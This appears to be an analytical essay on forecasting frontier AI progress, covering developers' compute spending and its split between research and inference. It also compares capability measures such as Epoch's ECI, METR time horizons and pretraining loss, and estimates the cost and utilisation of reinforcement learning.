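A forecast such as "Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense will exceed $100 billion in 2027" would be easy to resolve as long as the company keeps reporting that line item. Nobody would have to estimate utilisation or how long a training run lasted.

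Signed contracts also show part of a developer's future spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would total about $100 billion over those twelve months, so existing contracts cover about 70% of the projected total. No comparable document lists a developer's future training runs.

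Lenders are also financing general capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind one part of Anthropic's expansion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company will own and lease to Anthropic for five years. About $15.2 billion pays for five data centres to house them. The lenders rely on the lease payments, the equipment as collateral, and partial guarantees from Broadcom and Google. During the lease, Anthropic can use the chips for many training runs and to serve its customers.

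Changing prices are a problem for forecasts of total spending too. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending, $5.0 billion, went on short-term compute, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the premium were 50%, the same capacity under multi-year contracts would have cost $1.7 billion less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Its spending could then grow more slowly than its computing power, the reverse of what happened in the third quarter.

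Measuring capacity instead of dollars removes the effect of price. Epoch AI counts capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. By this measure, OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It grew about fourfold each year, while the electrical power of its data centres only tripled.

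But capacity is harder to observe than spending, especially for developers that belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory share chips with their parents' other businesses, and outsiders do not know exactly how they are divided. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Spending totals for these two developers have the same weakness. SpaceXAI's parent company rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a count based on chip ownership would include capacity that SpaceXAI's rivals use.

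### Research and sales in one budget

The main objection to forecasting total spending is that it includes the cost of serving customers as well as the cost of research. A developer whose product becomes popular has to buy more chips to run that product, so its total spending rises even if it does no more research than before.

Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply better data on compute spending. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that the compute and infrastructure figures reported from Anthropic's prospectus combine the cost of training new models with the cost of answering customers' requests. Sacra notes that the ratio of revenue to compute therefore does not reveal the company's gross margin. Neither source gives a separate amount for training.

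Using press reports from before the prospectus, Epoch AI roughly split Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for R&D (60%) and $2.7 billion for inference. The R&D figure is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of providing the service. The $6.8 billion total is at least consistent with the prospectus. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, between the $2.0 billion spent in the third quarter and the $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026.

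R&D's share of compute spending varies widely between companies. It was about 79% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. At OpenAI it was 74% in 2024 and roughly half in 2025. A $10 billion compute budget could include $9.5 billion of R&D at Z.ai's share, but only about $5 billion at OpenAI's 2025 share.

Changes in how one company splits its compute spending harm a forecast more, because they distort the trend. If OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is triple its previous budget, it spent about $17 billion in 2025, with about $8 billion each going to R&D and inference. Its total spending then grew by a factor of 2.5 between 2024 and 2025, while R&D compute grew by a factor of 1.7 and inference by 4.6. Using total spending to measure R&D would have overstated R&D's growth factor by nearly half. The inputs are approximate, but R&D's share of the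 budget fell, so the total clearly overstates R&D's growth.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown more slowly than its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, while compute spending was less than five times as high. These figures do not show how much of the spending went to research, because Anthropic could have earned more revenue per dollar spent on serving its models while its research spending grew at any of a range of rates.

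The same gap makes it hard to estimate the cost of Anthropic's runs from its budget. Suppose that half of its annualized third-quarter spending goes to R&D, and that the share for final runs is between OpenAI's and MiniMax's. Its final runs would then cost between $1.9 billion and $4.5 billion a year. That would be enough for a billion-dollar run, but Anthropic could instead be spending it on several smaller ones.

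Supporters of forecasting total compute spending can reply that a developer can move chips between research and serving. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to decide which work runs on which chips across several cloud providers. RL also relies on inference, so the same chips will often suit both research and serving. Supporters can therefore argue that a developer's entire capacity matters because the company could turn it to research. Given how OpenAI split its compute in 2025, moving half of its inference capacity to R&D would increase R&D compute by 50%.

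The reply is right about what a developer could do. A government worried about a sudden push to build a more powerful model would want to know the developer's total capacity, however the company is using it that month. But the reply is a much weaker defence of using the total to measure actual research. Moving chips away from paying customers loses revenue, and moving them away from research is also expensive. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In that quarter Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of extra capacity, which suggests that it had little to spare from either use. Some rented chips may also be too scattered for a large pretraining run, even if they can handle small experiments.

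R&D compute is therefore the better target for judging how fast a developer is building new models, but total spending is easier to check. More disclosure could make R&D compute easier to check too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and said it planned to have independent evaluators monitor such figures. In an early example, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to research led by AI in the week of 13 to 20 July. Without the dollar value of that R&D compute, these percentages cannot resolve a forecast of research spending. A single week is also too short a sample, because a large final run could take up much of the company's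 capacity one month and none the next.

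## The case for forecasting capability instead of cost

People who ask what a training run will cost, or what a developer will spend, usually want to know how capable AI will become. A forecaster can predict that directly by choosing a measure of ability and estimating when a model will reach a certain score. The case for this approach grew stronger in 2025, when OpenAI released a better model that had probably taken less compute to train than its predecessor.

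### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after a final training run that cost an estimated $390 million. Many people found the model disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5 followed in August and beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, which would cost $1.6 billion at 35% utilisation and $2 a chip-hour. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who extended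 the old pattern would have overestimated the cost of GPT-5 by a factor of four or more.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had begun to give more improvement per unit of compute. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Developers then learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little compute to begin with.

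Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers that are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

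OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training data, which people must design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and the public had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that influenced OpenAI's decision.

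The whole project probably cost more than GPT-4.5, even though the final run cost less. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025. In this case, R&D spending rose along with capability while the cost of the final run fell.

### Expensive runs and leading models

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models across benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much as an exam board might compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

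The table compares the scores of four models that had unusually expensive final runs to the best score of any model released by then. The scores come from data that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026.

| Model | Release | Estimated cost of final run | ECI | Best ECI by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 126.2 | 126.2 (GPT-4) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | $50 million | 129.0 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
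| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $390 million | 137.6 | 142.7 (o1) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | 146.9 | 147.5 (o3-pro) |

Only GPT-4 scored higher than every other model. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 4 trailed the leaders by less than the uncertainty in their scores, so they may have been level with them. GPT-4.5 was clearly behind OpenAI's own reasoning model o1, since the 90% intervals for their scores do not overlap. A very expensive run still put a developer close to the lead but no longer guaranteed it.

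Epoch AI found the same pattern in compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Had they kept up with the fivefold yearly growth of the largest runs, they would have used more than fifty times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best models from rival developers.

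DeepSeek provides a cleaner example because it made two models from the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI. DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7, slightly above GPT-4.5.

### The forecast for GPT-6

GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model, which Epoch called GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training could improve cheaply only while it was a tiny part of total compute. By one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Any further large increase would then require a much bigger budget, and OpenAI was about to get many more chips. If the prediction was right, the cost of a run and the quality of the model should have started rising together again.

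Epoch AI gave two reasons for doubt. The first is that a shortage of good pretraining data or of RL tasks could limit training. The second is that the comparison depends on what counts as training compute. If a large model writes the data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but it does not appear to have disclosed how much compute they used, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast yet. In November 2026 it published a chart of how well its base models predict unseen code. The chart plots the results by date, though Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished it had plotted them against training FLOP. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same on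 it and GPT-6.2 does far better than GPT-5.2. The improvement is weak evidence for the forecast, because better methods could have produced it without more compute.

The forecast's wording is also ambiguous. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6 before GPT-6, and a forecaster could argue that one of those was the "next flagship".

### Forecasting with the capabilities index

A forecast such as "some model will reach an ECI of 170 before 2027" avoids these problems, because Epoch AI publishes the scores. The index also has a fairly steady trend. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. Epoch AI calculates the current rate by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a new high score on release, most recently Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

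The line reaches 170 when extended to 1 January 2027. The 90% prediction interval for a leading model released that day is 166 to 176, a range equal to almost nine months of progress at the current rate. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, equal to nearly eleven months of progress at the same rate, although it was released only five months later.

Epoch AI looked for the 2024 speed-up in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch AI suspects that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A capability forecast therefore depends on which abilities its measure covers.

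### Task time horizons

METR expresses ability in units that are easier to picture. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

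The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons for software tasks:

- GPT-3.5: 30 seconds
- GPT-4: 4 minutes
- o1: 40 minutes
- GPT-5: 3 hours
- Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, newer data lowered the estimate to about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The list is consistent with the faster rate, since the horizon grew eighteenfold in the fourteen months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

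At that rate, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would have become nearly 90 hours by December, which is more than two working weeks. Measuring a horizon that long is difficult because METR needs tasks of that length and has to find out how long each one takes a person. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, includes a study of how modelling choices affect the estimates and another on the measure's limitations. METR has also developed its own capability index, which combines results differently.

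### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka explains, the calculation looks up the probability that the model gave to each correct token, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign and averages the results:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)

N is the number of tokens in the test text. Researchers also call the result log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

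In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published the losses of OpenAI's own base models on code from the company's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

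In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple ranges from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

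If better training methods caused the acceleration, forecasts of run costs would miss most of it. Suppose that within a year, new methods triple what a dollar of training achieves. A developer could then keep spending $500 million on its largest run and get a model that would have cost $1.5 billion a year earlier. Because the record cost would not change, a forecaster watching for the first billion-dollar run would see no sign of the improvement.

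But larger runs may have caused part of the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In gw's account, by early 2026 OpenAI could apply two years of accumulated research at once and had far more compute than its recent runs had used. If so, the cost of the largest run would have risen along with the improvement.

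A rough calculation supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by the same amount, loss can fall seven times as fast only if there are seven times as many tenfold increases a year. If OpenAI's effective compute had been tripling every year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 2,000-fold a year, which is implausible. If it had been growing by only a quarter each year, it would now have to grow about fivefold a year, which is the normal rate for the compute in frontier runs.

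Anthropic's data suggest the same thing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

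### What loss leaves out

Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on RL, which is a large omission. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, yet their ECI scores are 126 and 153. A forecaster who followed only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress between the two models.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve at a given loss. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov got similar results with code, web text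 and a mixture of other data, but he is unsure whether the finding applies to closed models like OpenAI's.

The measures also give different results for 2026. Progress measured by loss accelerated at OpenAI, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either the ECI or its own index. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and the mix of the two kinds of progress in OpenAI's models has changed over time. A forecast that "AI progress will speed up in 2027" could therefore come true on one measure but not another.

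### Falling prices for the same performance

Another weakness of dollar forecasts is that a fixed sum buys more ability every year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured this on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

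Other estimates of the decline differ. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Epoch AI had earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. In one example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to answer 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

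All these figures are prices for using a trained model. The cost of training a model to a given standard seems to fall more slowly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute requirement fell about 1.9-fold a year. Including the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar brings the fall in training cost to about 2.8-fold a year, well short of 13-fold.

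These experiments may understate progress at the frontier. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, and some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A developer may therefore also need a large training budget to benefit from the best ideas.

The cost of training a model and the cost of using it can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer can spend more on training a small model so that it can replace a larger one that costs more to run. A 13-fold fall in the price of use therefore does not mean that a $1 billion training run will cost $77 million next year.

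Still, the capability that the training milestone represents changes quickly. The earlier estimates of algorithmic and hardware gains imply that the cost of matching a given model falls 2.7- to 7.9-fold each year. At those rates, a $1 billion run at the end of 2027 would produce a model that would have cost between $7 billion and $62 billion two years earlier.

Capability forecasts need a price limit for the same reason. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. With prices falling five- to tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after one year. Two forecasters could disagree about when AI "can do" the job just because they have different budgets in mind.

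### Problems with capability targets

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer separate them, and its maintainers have to replace it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, counts this in favour of pretraining loss, which has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. An index like the ECI can add harder tests as models master the old ones, but each addition may change the scores of existing models.

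Epoch AI also revises its methods, and moved the ECI to a new statistical model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. In the September data, GPT-4o scored 129 and o3 scored 147. Lorica's article, written after the change, gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, so the gap grew from 18 points to 22 even though the models hadn't changed. Forecasters predicting an ECI score should therefore specify which version of the index will decide the result.

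Models with high benchmark scores do not always do useful work. Epoch AI tested the two models at the top of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Anyone who forecasts scores in order to predict economic change therefore also has to predict the gap between scores and useful work.

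Only the developer can measure a private base model's loss, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes. Even an evaluator with special access may be unable to share what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because developers divide text into tokens differently.

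The most serious objection for a government or an investor is that capability measures give little notice. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and developers sign contracts for chips well before using them, so a large increase in spending is visible early. But nobody can test a model until its developer has trained it. A falling loss gives some warning of a stronger model, but not of what it will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

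Extrapolating past scores gives earlier notice, but only while the trend lasts. If the ECI trend for models before the reasoning era had continued to June 2026, the leading model would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, and the difference equals almost three years of progress at the old rate. Spending data would not have corrected the forecast in time, because the methods that caused the change were cheap when developers first used them.

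## Whether reinforcement learning can be counted in the cost of a run

Much of the recent improvement in language models has come from reinforcement learning (RL), as with GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. RL was a negligible expense when forecasters began asking when a run would cost $1 billion. Defenders of this milestone can count RL as the second phase of the run and add its cost to that of pretraining. Denain and Wu already define the final training run this way. Critics can reply that the total is hard to calculate. An hour of RL does much less computation than an hour of pretraining, and RL depends on other work that may or may not belong in the total.

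### One cycle of RL

In RL, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the system has to keep switching between running the model and adjusting it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes this process in unusual detail.

Each cycle begins with a batch of tasks, such as bugs to fix in a program. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. Xiaomi's system takes 1,568 tasks per cycle and makes 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 in all. An attempt averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, because the model reasons in writing, uses tools and reads the results.

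A grader then scores the attempts. For code, it may run a set of tests. For work with no single right answer, another model can judge the result against a list of criteria (Patel and Kourabi, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Xiaomi also has a model compare the attempts at each task with one another, so that a neat solution scores higher than a clumsy one that passes the same tests.

The next step is to work out how good each attempt was relative to the others at the same task. In a simple version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the calculation is:

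advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at that task

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successes more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Xiaomi's system discards such groups, although the company has already paid to generate them.

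Finally, the system copies the updated parameters to the chips that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

### Why an hour of RL does less computation

Generating the attempts takes fewer operations than learning from them. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token and the usual six to learn from it. If the system trains on every token it generates, updates make up three-quarters of the computation.

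Generation nevertheless takes most of the time. It accounted for 70–80% of training time in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) and over 70% in *ROSE* (2026), which studied models that use tools. The model has to generate tokens one after another, and for each one the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which leaves the parts that do arithmetic idle much of the time. An update is faster because the text is already complete, so the chip can process a whole attempt at once.

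These figures give a rough idea of utilisation. If generation takes 70% of the time but does only a quarter of the computation, a chip does about seven times as much work per hour during updates as during generation. If updates ran at 35% utilisation, generation would run at 5% and the RL phase as a whole at 14%.

A chip can generate many attempts at once, so that each fetch from memory serves all of them, but attempts vary greatly in length. As the short ones finish, each chip has fewer left to work on, and eventually some chips have none. In the *ROSE* measurements, three-quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation phase. In an example from *BatchGen* (2026), with 256 attempts on 16 chips, the last eight or fewer attempts took 30–80% of the generation time.

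Tools cause further delays. In one system described in *RollArt* (2025), an average cycle lasted 366 seconds, and the model generated text for only 54% of that time. When the model's simulated environment failed to respond, the average rose to 513 seconds, and resetting the environment took 78% of the time spent on attempts.

Engineers have found ways to recover some of the lost time. Once Xiaomi's system has enough finished attempts for an update, it interrupts the others and resumes them in the next cycle, though it must then reprocess the text already generated. With this change, generation accounts for 43.8% of the total cost, updates for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%. On the same count of operations, generation is about a third as efficient as updating, instead of a seventh. But *TIDE* (2026), published in November, found that idle and underused chips wasted 17–40% of the chip-hours in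 each cycle on the systems it measured.

RL can also run on different hardware from pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updated its model on its own training cluster and generated attempts on clusters run by another company, Fireworks AI. The simulated programming environments ran on general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. Cursor also ran the model in a four-bit number format but calculated corrections in an eight-bit one, and a chip's peak speed depends on the format. The standard cost formula uses only one peak speed and one hourly price, so an accurate estimate would have to treat each part of RL separately.

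### From FLOP to dollars

The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example cost about $160 million at 35% utilisation and $2 a chip-hour. If the same amount of computation were RL at 10% utilisation, it would need 281 million chip-hours instead of 80 million and cost about $560 million.

The 10% figure for utilisation in RL is uncertain, because Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% in the main text of their article but 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric means of these ranges are 10% and about 3%, so the choice between them changes the estimated cost of RL by a factor of three. Even if RL takes only 5% as much computation as pretraining, it adds about 11% to the cost of pretraining at 10% utilisation and 36% at 3%, using the middle of their range for pretraining utilisation.

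The table shows the total cost, in millions of dollars, of 10^26 FLOP of pretraining at 35% utilisation plus different amounts of RL.

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining FLOP | RL at 20% utilisation | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 163 | 166 | 172 | 217 |
| 10% | 189 | 217 | 273 | 722 |
| 100% | 441 | 722 | 1,284 | 5,779 |

*EngGPT2* (2026) is one of the few papers to give both chip-hours and FLOP for each phase of training. Post-training took 4,000 of the model's 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6%, but only 0.6% of its FLOP. A chip-hour of post-training therefore did about 38% as much computation as a chip-hour of pretraining, fairly close to the 29% expected if utilisation were 10% in post-training and 35% in pretraining. EngGPT2 is a small model, though, and its post-training included fine-tuning as well as alignment.

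Runs can therefore reach FLOP milestones in a different order from dollar milestones. Suppose one developer uses 6 × 10^26 FLOP on pretraining alone, and another uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, half of it for RL. At 35% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL, the first run costs $963 million and the second $1.08 billion. The second run passes the $1 billion milestone with half as much computation, but it does not reach a legal threshold of, say, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the first run passes.

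Estimates of RL's cost that start from FLOP have to assume a utilisation rate, whereas estimates that start from chip-hours already include the time chips spend waiting. A dollar milestone can therefore cover RL without much difficulty if developers disclose their chip-hours, but estimates by outsiders who know only a model's approximate FLOP will have much wider margins of error than before.

### How large RL has become

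Post-training sometimes used less than the 1% of pretraining compute that was typical before September 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which post-training used only 5,000. DeepSeek then trained R1 from the same base model with 147,000 chip-hours of RL, about 5% of the pretraining total, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

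The tenfold growth every four months that Epoch AI cited matches an OpenAI chart, which showed ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the chart almost certainly counted only reinforcement learning. The chart showed an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and that version could already solve about a quarter of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A model with so little total training could not have done that.

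Outside estimates of the cost of RL can be far off. The same article put the RL for DeepSeek-R1 at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining, but the 147,000 chip-hours come to $294,000 at $2 an hour.

It also quotes a January 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that spending on RL was "small for all players". He said that spending $1 million could bring huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

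xAI soon made a much larger claim. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), published that July, the company said it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI used ten times as much compute for RL on Grok 4 as on Grok 3.

"Pretraining scale" could mean equal chip-hours or equal FLOP. Suppose pretraining and RL each took half of Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours. If utilisation was 35% in pretraining and 10% in RL, RL would have used only 29% as much computation as pretraining. If RL instead made up half of the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have needed about 700 million chip-hours at 10% utilisation, nearly three times the estimate for the entire run. Either xAI's RL ran at much higher than 10% utilisation, or RL was well under half of the FLOP, or at least one of the estimates for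 the whole run is wrong.

The industry as a whole did not increase post-training compute at OpenAI's pace, which would have brought it level with pretraining compute by May 2025. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining when the model came out, and that the figure for Alibaba's Qwen team was about 5% in January 2026.

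Xiaomi's October 2026 report is more helpful than most because it gives the cost of RL in dollars. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The model has 42 billion active parameters per token and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb pretraining took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $12 million at 35% utilisation or $28 million at 15%. RL therefore cost between 9% and 21% as much as pretraining. It probably used a smaller percentage of pretraining's FLOP, about 6% if RL ran at 10% utilisation.

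| Model | Date | RL or post-training relative to pretraining | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5% | Chip-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Under 5% (outside estimate) | Compute |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "Pretraining scale" | Not stated |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | About 5% (outside estimate) | Compute |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | 9–21% (calculated above) | Dollars |

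RL has grown since 2024, but the ratio of RL to pretraining varies too much between developers for a forecaster to assume a standard one. A model with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and RL at 10% utilisation would cost $189 million in total if RL used 5% as much FLOP as pretraining, and $722 million if it used the same amount. The ratio also depends on who paid for pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so Cursor paid only for some additional pretraining and the RL.

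### Whether more RL is worth its price

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns as developers scale it up. Epoch AI described his argument and replied to it in February 2026.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing how the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rises with compute. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord found similar patterns in o3's training curve and in comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5. He also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. The developer pays for training once but pays for the extra length every time someone uses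 the model.

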